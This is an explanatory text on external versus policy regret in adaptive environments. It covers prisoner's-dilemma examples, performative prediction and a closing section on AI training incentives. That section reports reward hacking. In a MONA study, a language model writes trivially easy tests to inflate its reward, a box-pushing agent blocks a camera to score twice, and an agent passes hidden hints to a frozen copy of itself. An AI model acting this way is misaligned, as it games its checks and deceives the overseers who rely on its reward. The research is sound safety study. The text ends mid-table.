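Hu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. They measured regret against NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight, and against SPY, a fund that tracks the whole index. COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to both, while ordinary Hedge fell far behind. NVIDIA is a demanding comparator partly because Hu and colleagues could select it after seeing ten years of prices, and one decade isn't enough to tell how much of its lead was luck. An investor could have chosen SPY on the first day, so that comparator doesn't benefit from hindsight.

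## Whether the environment would have reacted differently

Anyone can look up what NVIDIA shares bought in 2015 would have earned a small investor, because the purchase would hardly have changed their price. A fund large enough to buy a tenth of the company can't rely on the same record. Its orders would have pushed the price up, and the recorded prices only show what the shares returned without those orders.

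### Two formulas

In an adaptive environment, we can write the reward in round t as rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), where aₜ is the current action and the earlier actions are the history. Regret against the best fixed action then has two possible meanings:

external regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(**a₁, …, aₜ₋₁**, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(**a, …, a**, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

The formulas differ only in the history, shown in bold. External regret scores the alternative on the history the agent produced, and policy regret on the history the alternative would have produced. In an oblivious environment the history makes no difference, so the two are equal.

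Arora, Dekel and Tewari, who introduced the term "policy regret", describe the comparator in external regret as a player who secretly plays one sequence of actions while the environment reacts to a different one. No agent could be in that position, and they find it unclear why anyone should care how well such a player would do.

### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. Here are the results of 100 rounds for two simple agents.

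| | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent earns | 300 | 104 |
| Cooperating against the recorded moves | 300 | 3 |
| Defecting against the recorded moves | 500 | 104 |
| **External regret** | **200** | **0** |
| Cooperating from the start | 300 | 300 |
| Defecting from the start | 104 | 104 |
| **Policy regret** | **0** | **196** |

If the agent always cooperates, so does tit-for-tat, and the agent earns 300. Defecting against those 100 recorded cooperations would earn 500, but no agent can earn that against tit-for-tat, because it answers each defection with a defection in the next round. The most an agent can earn is 302, by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. If the agent always defects, it earns 104. The record then contains one cooperation and 99 defections, and defecting is the best reply to all of them. External regret is therefore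 zero for the agent that earns 104 and 200 for the agent that earns 300.

Every agent with low external regret does badly here. Defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating against any given move, so each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to external regret. An agent whose external regret is at most 10 can therefore cooperate in at most 10 of the 100 rounds. Each time it cooperates, it loses at least 1 in that round and gains at most 4 in the next, when tit-for-tat cooperates in return, so it earns at most 104 + 10 × 3 = 134 in total. Hedge's guarantee also holds in adaptive environments, so over a long game Hedge has to learn to defect against tit-for-tat.

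Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an agent can get low external regret either by doing well or by lowering the scores of the alternatives. Their example is an action that makes the environment impose a loss of 1 on every action in the next round. An agent that plays this action forever loses about 1 per round, but so does every alternative scored on the same record, so its regret stops growing. In their words, it is "learning how to make its competitors look bad". The agent that always defects does the same thing, because its defections reduce the value of cooperating from 300 to 3.

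Calculating policy regret requires knowing how the environment would have reacted, which the record doesn't show. Suppose it shows 100 rounds of mutual cooperation. If the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, the agent's policy regret is 0. If the opponent would have cooperated no matter what, defecting throughout would have earned 500, and the agent's policy regret is 200. The record is the same in both cases, and so is the external regret, which is 200.

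### Mistakes that can't be undone

External regret can always be kept low, but Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no agent has low policy regret in every adaptive environment. For any agent, they pick an action A that it has some nonzero probability p of playing in the first round. The loss in the first round is 0. In every round after that, the agent loses 1 if it started with A and 0 if it didn't, whatever it does later.

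The agent's expected total loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while any fixed action other than A loses nothing. With two actions, the agent must start with one of them at least half the time, so in some environment its policy regret over 1,000 rounds is at least 499.5. Its external regret there is 0, because all actions lose the same amount in every round.

Skill could not have helped, because the agent learns which action was bad only after making the one decision that mattered. The comparator avoids the loss only because the maximum in the formula is taken with the environment already known.

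Environments can also exploit a particular algorithm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe one that simulates Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability Exp3 gives it. Exp3's probabilities even out, so with two actions it ends up losing about 1/2 per round. An agent that always played the same action would lose less and less, because the simulated Exp3 would turn away from that action. (An environment that predicts the choice itself, rather than its probability, raises further problems.)

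To get a positive result, researchers have to assume that agents can recover from their mistakes. In their 2006 work on "reactive environments", De Farias and Megiddo assumed that an agent can learn the true value of any fixed action, at any point in the game, by repeating it long enough. This assumption rules out the environment in the proof, where an agent that started with A can never find out what the other actions would have earned. De Farias and Megiddo didn't state their results as regret bounds, so their results are hard to compare with later ones.

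### Holding each action for a block of rounds

The more common assumption is bounded memory. An environment has a memory of m if its rewards depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious environment has a memory of 0. A broker who charges a commission each time the investor switches stocks creates an environment with a memory of 1, and so does an opponent who plays tit-for-tat.

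In 2002 Merhav, Ordentlich, Seroussi and Weinberger found an algorithm for such environments under full feedback, with policy regret of order T^(2/3). Arora, Dekel and Tewari found a simple method that also works under bandit feedback and can use any standard algorithm. The method divides the game into blocks of τ rounds. At the start of each block the standard algorithm picks an action, and the agent plays it for the whole block. The algorithm then receives the average loss over the block, as if the block had been a single round.

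Against tit-for-tat, defecting earns more in any single round, but cooperating earns more over a block of 10 rounds. If the agent cooperated in the previous block, cooperating earns an average of 3 per round and defecting earns 1.4. If it defected in the previous block, the averages are 2.7 and 1. A standard algorithm that receives these averages will learn to cooperate. Blocks of three rounds are already long enough for cooperating to earn more in both cases.

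If the standard algorithm's external regret after J decisions is at most R(J), and blocks are longer than the environment's memory, then

policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the algorithm's own regret. The algorithm makes only T/τ decisions, but each one counts for τ rounds. The second term covers the first m rounds of each block, when the environment may still be reacting to the previous block's action. Each of these rounds can distort the comparison by at most 1. The last term covers an incomplete block at the end.

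Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The table shows this for a million rounds, a memory of 1 and a standard algorithm with R(J) = √J. None of the block lengths in the table leaves an incomplete block.

| Block length | Number of blocks | Algorithm's own regret | Reactions to the previous block | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 103,162 |
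| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 32,623 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |

A block length of about T^(1/3), which is 100 here, balances the two terms and gives a bound of order T^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. For Exp3 with K actions, the bound is (m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), plus smaller terms.

The agent can use this method without knowing m, but knowing it helps. The agent can then leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average, so that the standard algorithm gets the kind of feedback it would get in an oblivious environment, and can choose longer blocks when m is larger. In the simplified example with m = 8, the bound is 9 × T^(2/3) with blocks of T^(1/3) rounds, and 4 × T^(2/3) with blocks four times as long.

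The method also works for larger comparison sets. If the comparator may switch actions up to s times, the switches affect at most s blocks, which adds at most sτ to the bound. Arora, Dekel and Tewari also define policy versions of internal and swap regret, where the environment reacts to the edited sequence of actions, and the same bound holds for them.

### Why blocks are nearly the best method

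Arora, Dekel and Tewari didn't know whether a better algorithm could reach √T, the usual rate for external regret. In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir showed that no algorithm can under bandit feedback, even if the environment's only reaction is to add 1 to the learner's loss each time it changes action.

The proof uses two actions. The loss of one follows a random walk, moving up or down by about 1 in every round. The loss of the other is always higher or always lower by a fixed gap, which is 0.01 in a game of a million rounds. An agent that stays with one action sees only a random walk and learns nothing about which action is better. When it switches, the change in its loss contains the gap, but also a random step about 100 times as large. It therefore needs about 100² = 10,000 switches to identify the better action,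 and these add 10,000 to its total loss. If it switches much less often, it has to guess, and a wrong guess also adds 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Both amounts are of order T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds.

Under full feedback, the agent would see both losses in the first round and know which action is better. Follow the Lazy Leader, an algorithm designed to switch rarely, achieves √T regret with switching costs under full feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call their result the first proof that bandit feedback makes learning harder in terms of T, even with only a few actions. But they also prove that when the environment's memory is 2 and its rewards can depend on the earlier actions in any way, the rate is again T^(2/3), even with full feedback.

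| How the environment reacts | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | √T | √T |
| It charges for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| It depends in any way on the last few actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| It depends on the whole history | T | T |

These rates for policy regret leave out constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, they correspond to 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000.

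A random walk can drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, so these lower bounds apply only if losses can too. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) removed this weakness for bandit feedback. There, each round's loss is the loss of an earlier round plus a small random step. The earlier round is found by writing the current round's number in binary and changing the last 1 to a 0. Round 180 is based on round 176, which is based on 160, then 128, then 0, so the loss in round 180 contains only four random steps instead of 180. Over a million rounds, no loss contains more than 20 steps, which keeps the losses within range. Each switch still reveals very little, because few pairs of linked rounds have one round before the switch and the other after it.

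A logarithmic factor still separated the lower bound of Dekel and colleagues from the block method's upper bound. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) closed this gap for environments that are oblivious apart from a penalty for switching actions. The best possible rate in these environments is K^(1/3)T^(2/3) divided by (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3), so playing a single action throughout each block is not quite optimal. With two actions and a million rounds, the divisor is about 5.6. Gan's algorithm also divides the game into blocks, but it switches actions at random times within them, up to four times per block. It gets more information from each switch by giving more weight to losses observed close to it.

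All of these lower bounds rely on losses that are dependent across rounds. When each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieve regret of nearly √T with switching costs, using only on the order of log log T switches.

### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

An agent can have low policy regret and still have high external regret, as the always-cooperating agent shows in the prisoner's dilemma, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding measure there. In 2018 Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that in some environments no agent can keep both low. Their example has two actions, 1 and 0, and three possible rewards. It can be pictured as a machine that runs only if its owner maintained it (action 1) on both of the last two days, where maintenance takes half the working day.

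| Last two days | Today | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained both times | Skip maintenance (0) | 1 |
| Maintained both times | Maintain (1) | 1/2 |
| Anything else | Either | 0 |

If we ignore the first two days, an owner who always maintains the machine earns 300 over 600 days. No owner can earn more, so the policy regret is 0. But on each of those days, skipping maintenance would have earned 1 instead of 1/2, so the external regret is 300. An owner who repeatedly maintains the machine for two days and then skips one earns 1 every third day, or 200 in total. This owner takes the more profitable action whenever the machine runs, and on the other days neither action earns anything. The external regret is therefore 0, but the policy regret is 100.

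No compromise keeps both regrets low. External regret is 1/2 for each day the machine runs and the owner maintains it. Policy regret is 300 minus what the owner earns. When we add the two, the external regret cancels the earnings from maintenance days, which leaves 300 minus the number of days the owner skips maintenance while the machine is running. Each of those days requires two days of maintenance before it, so there can be at most 200. The two regrets therefore add up to at least 100, which is a sixth of the number of days, and this fraction is the same for a game of any length.

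The machine owner with an external regret of 300 is following the best possible plan. An evaluator who used external regret here would recommend skipping maintenance whenever the machine works, which would cost the owner a third of their income.

### Opponents that learn slowly

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that this conflict may not arise in practice, because real opponents usually pursue their own interests instead of trying to maximize someone's regret. They consider two players who use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the last m moves it observed would hardly change its action probabilities. Hedge and Exp3 both qualify when their learning rates are about 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Summed over the game, the changes in their probabilities are at most about m√T. When m is 5 and T is 10,000, that is 500, or an average of 0.05 per round.

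If the opponent hardly reacts to the agent's last m moves, the opponent's recorded moves are nearly the same as the ones the alternative would have faced. Over T rounds, policy regret can then exceed external regret by at most an amount proportional to m√T, so an agent with low external regret also has low policy regret.

However, the proof uses a weaker definition of policy regret than the one above. It scores the alternative in each round as if the agent had switched to it only m rounds earlier. The two definitions agree when the opponent's memory is bounded by m, but Hedge depends on all earlier rounds. The following game shows why the difference matters, with the agent's payoff first in each cell.

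| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Agent plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U always earns the agent 1 more than D, so an agent with low external regret plays U. An opponent using Hedge then learns to play L, and the agent earns 1 per round. If the agent had played D from the start, the opponent would have learned to play R, and the agent would have earned almost 2 per round. When m is 5, the weaker definition evaluates D against an opponent that has barely begun to adjust, so D appears to earn close to 0. The agent therefore has no policy regret under this definition, but about 1 per round under the full definition.

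The theorem also doesn't cover tit-for-tat, which is unstable because its next move depends entirely on the agent's last move.

### Policy equilibrium

The coarse correlated equilibria described earlier assume that when one player switches to a fixed action, the others carry on as before. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a corresponding equilibrium for opponents who react. In the simplest case, each player has a reaction rule, which gives their next move for each possible last move by the opponent. A policy equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of reaction rules that meets the following condition for the first player, and the same condition for the second:

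average of u(a, b) in actual play ≥ average of u(x, g(x)) for every fixed action x

Here u is the first player's payoff, a and b are the two players' moves, and g is the second player's reaction rule. The right-hand side is what the first player would earn by always playing x, after the opponent has responded to x. "Actual play" means the long-run frequencies of moves when both players follow their rules. If the rules allow more than one long-run pattern, at least one of them must meet the condition for both players.

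Two players who both use tit-for-tat can cooperate forever and each earn 3 per round. If one always defected, the other would defect too, and the first would earn 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a policy equilibrium. It isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium, because defecting against an opponent who keeps cooperating would earn 5.

Players with no policy regret converge to the set of policy equilibria, which is larger than the set of coarse correlated equilibria. It includes better outcomes, such as mutual cooperation, but the players may still end up with a bad one. The definition covers only two players with a fixed memory, and Arora, Dinitz and colleagues leave open how to extend it to three or more players, who could also react to each other's reactions.

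### Comparators that react too

A fixed action is a weak comparator in a game where the opponent reacts. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines repeated policy regret, in which the comparator can react to the opponent's moves and change its strategy over time. The opponent keeps the same strategy, but its moves change in response to the comparator's.

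When two tit-for-tat players meet, the best such comparator cooperates until the last round and then defects. That defection gains 2, so the player's total regret against this comparator is 2 however long the game lasts. But the player's external regret is 2 per round.

This standard is impossible to meet without further assumptions, and limiting the opponent's memory to a few rounds is not enough. For example, an unforgiving opponent might cooperate in the first round, and afterwards only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It looks back only one round, but if the agent ever defects, it defects in every later round, because each of its own defections triggers the next. Until the agent defects, it can't tell this opponent from one that always cooperates.

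Suppose the agent first defects in round t of 100. Its policy regret against the best fixed action is then at least 198 − 2t against the unforgiving opponent and at least 2t − 2 against the other. These bounds add up to 196 for every t, and an agent that never defects has regrets of 0 and 200. So every agent, even one that chooses t at random, has an average regret of at least 98 against one of the two opponents. In longer games, this minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues prove their impossibility result with a similar opponent, which chooses its second-round move based on the agent's first move and then repeats it.

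They also show that the comparator must not change its strategy too quickly or remember the whole game. With a perfect memory, it can count the rounds, so even a fixed strategy can prescribe a different action for each one. It could then predict every coin toss correctly, like the unrestricted sequences discussed earlier.

For their positive results, Liu and colleagues therefore assume that older rounds have less influence on the player's behavior. If two histories agree on the most recent rounds, the player's move probabilities after each must be nearly equal, and the permitted difference shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds that agree. If it halves with each round, nine identical rounds limit it to about 0.1%. Tit-for-tat, the example that motivates the new measure, does not meet this condition, and neither does the unforgiving opponent. Both cooperate with certainty after some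 histories and never after others. Versions that sometimes move at random can meet it, because the agent then has some chance of restoring cooperation after a mistake.

Even with fading memories, the problem is hard to compute. Liu and colleagues give one algorithm that reduces repeated policy regret directly if the opponents change their strategies slowly. The number of rounds it needs to bring the regret per round down to ε is proportional to 1/ε⁴ and to the total change in the comparator's and opponents' strategies. If that total is 1, a target of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds and a target of 0.01 takes 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

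Another of their algorithms uses a simpler measure of regret, based on changing the strategy in only one round at a time but including the effects on later rounds. They tested it on the stag hunt, where two players earn 1 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. A player who hunts a stag alone earns 0.1, while the other earns 0.8. Hunting a stag together and both hunting hares are both equilibria. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, reducing this regret led the players to the better equilibrium more often.

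### Opponents whose responses never change

Learning can be much faster if the opponent always responds to the same behavior in the same way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games with many episodes, in which each side sees only part of what is going on. In each episode, the learner follows a policy, a complete plan for acting on what it observes. The opponent's policy depends on the learner's last m policies through a fixed rule. The comparator is the best fixed policy, scored against the responses the opponent would have made to it.

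Arora's algorithm tracks all the models of the game and the opponent that fit the data. It picks the policy with the highest expected reward under any of these models and plays it for an epoch, which is a long block of episodes. It ignores the data from the first m − 1 episodes of each epoch, while the opponent is still adjusting. The maximum length of an epoch doubles each time, but the algorithm ends an epoch early if the data contradict the model it used to choose the policy. Without this test, it could spend a constant fraction of the game on a bad policy.

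The resulting policy regret is of order √T, where T is the number of episodes, instead of T^(2/3). In the block method's setting, rewards can change arbitrarily over time, so the learner has to keep switching actions to find out which is best now. The example with a million rounds had 10,000 blocks. When the opponent's rule is fixed, what the learner finds out stays true, and a million episodes contain at most 20 epochs that run to their full length. The algorithm may end many more epochs early, but Arora shows that the regret from waiting for the opponent to adjust never dominates the total. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate, even against an opponent that doesn't react at all.

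One of Arora's examples is a self-driving car among human drivers who adapt to it. The guarantee would apply there only if the drivers responded similarly to similar driving styles, and if their response to any one style did not change as they got used to the car.

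## Whether an agent gets credit for changing what it is judged on

Policy regret takes other drivers' reactions into account, so a self-driving car gets credit if its driving style makes them more careful. Few people would object to this, but a recommender would get credit in the same way for making its users easier to please, which changes the standard they judge it by.

### Christiano's two guarantees

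In his post on Arbital, Christiano describes a game with many rounds. In each round the agent gets an input, chooses an output y, and then sees a function f that scores every possible output. Its payoff is f(y). In practice, f may come from a person who rates the outputs, and y may already have affected that person's judgment.

An agent can do well in this game in two senses. A fixed-score guarantee, as we can call it, promises that for any fixed sequence of inputs and functions f, the agent does almost as well as the best strategy in a comparison class. A fixed-response guarantee promises the same for any fixed sequence of inputs and maps from y to f, so the comparator faces the scores that its own outputs would have produced. (Policy regret makes the same allowance for effects on later rounds.)

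Suppose a recommender shows its users either a documentary or a gossip show on each of 1,000 days, and its reward is their rating. After watching a documentary, users would rate documentaries 0.6 and gossip shows 0.5. Watching a gossip show makes them less demanding for the rest of the day, so they would then rate documentaries 0.9 and gossip shows 0.8.

| | Always shows documentaries | Always shows gossip |
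|---|---|---|
| Recommender earns | 600 | 800 |
| Documentaries on the recorded scores | 600 | 900 |
| Gossip on the recorded scores | 500 | 800 |
| **Regret with fixed scores** | **0** | **100** |
| Documentaries, with the users' response | 600 | 600 |
| Gossip, with the users' response | 800 | 800 |
| **Regret with fixed responses** | **200** | **0** |

Documentaries score 0.1 higher than gossip in either mood, so a recommender with low fixed-score regret has to show documentaries nearly every day. Showing gossip raises all scores by 0.3, but the recommender gets no credit for that increase. A recommender with low fixed-response regret does get credit for it, and has to show gossip nearly every day because the increase outweighs the 0.1 difference.

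But a fixed-score guarantee doesn't rule out influence. Suppose gossip instead gives users a taste for gossip, and after watching it they would rate documentaries 0.3 and gossip 0.8. A recommender that always shows gossip then has no regret in either sense. It gets no credit for creating the new taste, but it can still satisfy that taste once it exists.

Christiano writes that fixed-score guarantees are typically easier to obtain than fixed-response guarantees, and the agent's feedback explains why. The agent learns all of f, so it can calculate what any other output would have scored under f, which amounts to full feedback. For a fixed-response guarantee, it would also need the function that a different output would have produced. It never sees that function, so its feedback is effectively bandit feedback.

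He also thinks that fixed-score guarantees are more useful for controlling AI. A companion post, *Approval directed agents*, explains why with the example of an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur is clever enough, he learns that the ratings are whatever Hugh eventually enters, but he "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because he is trying to predict the ratings and gains nothing by changing them.

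The drawback is that such an agent also gives up useful influence. A music service could have the same numbers as the recommender. Unfamiliar music scores 0.1 lower than familiar music on any given day, but hearing it makes people enjoy all music more. Many listeners would want the service to play it. But because the scores are the same in both cases, a fixed-score guarantee would steer the service away from unfamiliar music just as it steers the recommender away from gossip.

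Arthur's decisions are also limited by what Hugh can recognize as good. In chess, Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur knew better ones. To address this, Christiano suggests imagining a more capable Hugh, who has hours to consider each move and help from computers and assistants.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A bank that expects a customer to default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions of this kind performative and define two standards for them. Let L(θ, θ′) be the average loss of model θ′ on the data that arise when model θ is in use. Then

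θ is stable if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, θ′) for every model θ′

θ is optimal if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every model θ′

A stable model has the lowest loss when every model is tested on the data that the stable model brings about. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that it would bring about. These two standards correspond to Christiano's two guarantees, with data in place of scores.

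In an example of theirs, with invented details, a website forecasts whether new restaurants will survive their first year, and a high forecast attracts customers. A restaurant given a 50% forecast has a 70% chance of surviving, and each additional 10 percentage points in the forecast raises that chance by 2 points. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for survival and 0 for closure.

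Suppose the site first forecasts that 70% of restaurants will survive, and 74% do. It then changes its forecast to 74%, and 74.8% survive. If it keeps updating this way, its forecast approaches 75%, where the forecast and the survival rate agree.

| Forecast | Survival rate | Average loss | Lowest loss possible at that survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 | 0.1789 |

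The optimal forecast is wrong by nearly 7 percentage points, and anyone who checked it against the outcomes would conclude that the site exaggerates. But the exaggeration attracts customers, which moves the survival rate further from 50% and makes it easier to predict. If we hold outcomes fixed, the stable forecast has a regret of 0 and the optimal one 0.0044. If we account for the customers' response, the stable forecast has a regret of 0.0042 and the optimal one 0.

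The gap between the stable and optimal forecasts grows as the forecast has a stronger effect on survival. If each 10 points of forecast raised the chance of survival by 2.9 points instead of 2, the stable forecast would be 78%. The optimal forecast would be 98%, although only 84% of restaurants would survive under it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data don't react too strongly and the loss function is smooth and curves upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. A traffic app that sends everyone to the road that was empty yesterday could switch between two roads forever. Perdomo and colleagues also give similar conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together. Similarly, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats a stable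 model as a good approximation to the optimal one only under certain assumptions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable and optimal models can be far apart in general.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, turn the optimal model into a comparator for a learner that deploys a sequence of models θ₁, …, θ_T. In the notation above, leaving out the average over the learner's random choices,

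performative regret = Σₜ L(θₜ, θₜ) − T × min_θ L(θ, θ)

A learner that settles on a stable but suboptimal model therefore never becomes no-regret. With a forecast of 75%, the restaurant site falls behind by 0.0042 per round, or 42 over 10,000 rounds, however accurate that forecast is.

To reach the optimal model, the learner has to explore, but it gets more information than a bandit algorithm would use. After deploying one model, it can calculate the loss of every other model on the resulting data, though not how the data would have changed under those models. With a forecast of 75% in use, for example, the site can calculate that a forecast of 20% would have had a loss of 0.49 on the same restaurants. If it knows that a 10-point change in the forecast shifts survival by at most 2 points, then a forecast of 20% could not lower the survival rate below 64%. The loss would still be at least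 0.42, so the site can rule out that forecast without publishing it.

The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues extends this reasoning to models with many parameters. Its regret is of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × c^(d/(d+2))

where c measures how strongly the data react and how much that affects the loss, and d is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearly optimal models can differ. When d is 1, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 564 for c = 1 and 146 for c = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the data don't react at all, only √T remains, which is 100.

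### Learners that change their own data

An algorithm that could gain by influencing its data doesn't necessarily learn to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when it does. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues consider driving readers away a form of cheating, but they don't object to all such shifts. A collision warning also changes its own data when it makes drivers brake, as it is meant to.

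In one of two simple tests, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The learner fails the test if it gives up accuracy now to make later rounds easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects loses 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's objective to the current reward alone, so it passes by defecting. Under policy regret it would fail by defecting, because always cooperating would have earned it 1/2 more per round.

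Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. *Partial Agency*, a post on the mathematics of such short-sighted learning, suggests that this is because training adjusts a network to reduce its loss on each example. Training therefore usually selects against doing worse on one example to do better on others, even when that would reduce the total loss.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher rewards when they were compared, so the procedure copied them. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent comparisons. They occurred even with a comparison after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too.

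Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed without any such selection. The agent was told to maximize only its immediate reward, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, so it did not reliably ignore the future. Because it mostly repeated its previous move, most of its rewards for cooperating came after cooperation, and most for defecting came after defection. Its estimates for the two actions therefore stayed close together, although defecting always gives 1/2 more reward in the current round.

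Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, apparently because less accurate recommenders couldn't exploit their influence. This influence was built into the simulation, so the results don't show how large the effect is on a real platform.

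Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from its influence. This brought failures in both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations with very frequent comparisons, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It didn't work well for the news recommender.

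*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) raises a similar problem for evaluations of language models, because a model's behavior affects which tasks people bring to it. Suppose a chatbot solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and users bring equal numbers of each, so its success rate is 60%. If users notice the failures and stop bringing three quarters of their hard tasks, the success rate rises to 78%, although the chatbot hasn't improved and people bring it fewer tasks.

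### Training on approval instead of outcomes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if high rewards follow it, including rewards many steps later. An agent can therefore learn to prepare an exploit in one step and benefit from it in a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove this incentive while keeping the agent's ability to work toward distant goals. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later. The agent's foresight then has to come from plans that the overseer understands.

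Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. As with Christiano's fixed scores, an agent trained this way gets no credit for changing how people will judge it later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as several with the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests it had never seen. With another training method, MONA, the measured reward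 was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same ratings, and each was run ten times. The measured reward ranked the two methods in the wrong order because the ordinarily trained model had learned to make its own tests easier.

In another experiment, an agent's task was to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each step lost 0.01, so the agent scored higher if it used a few extra steps to block the camera with one box and then pushed both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for the neural-network agents from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds the best result from Heath's own runs.

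| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a program that already knew how to do the task properly, which no overseer of a difficult task would have. Heath replaced it with a model trained on examples to tell intended behavior from cheating. His agents no longer cheated, but they seldom completed the task either. He trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to discover a trick that requires two of them, so his results don't show whether learned approval prevents cheating in a competent agent.

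Approval can also bring the problem back if it depends on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's result as the approval for the first step. The agent learned to pass hidden hints to the copy, and so still benefited from later rewards. They conclude that the overseer should judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turned out.

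That requirement can rule out good actions whose value the overseer doesn't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, "Move 37", that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. They also note that MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time but recommended researching it for much more capable ones.

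### Baselines for side effects

Agents also change things that have nothing to do with their reward. A robot may break a vase because the shortest path leads through it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage this by subtracting a penalty in every step:

reward − β × (difference between the actual state and a baseline state)

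The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The comparator here is a state of the world, and the choice of state determines which changes the agent is penalized for.

| Baseline state | What the agent pays for | Behavior this can invite |
|---|---|---|
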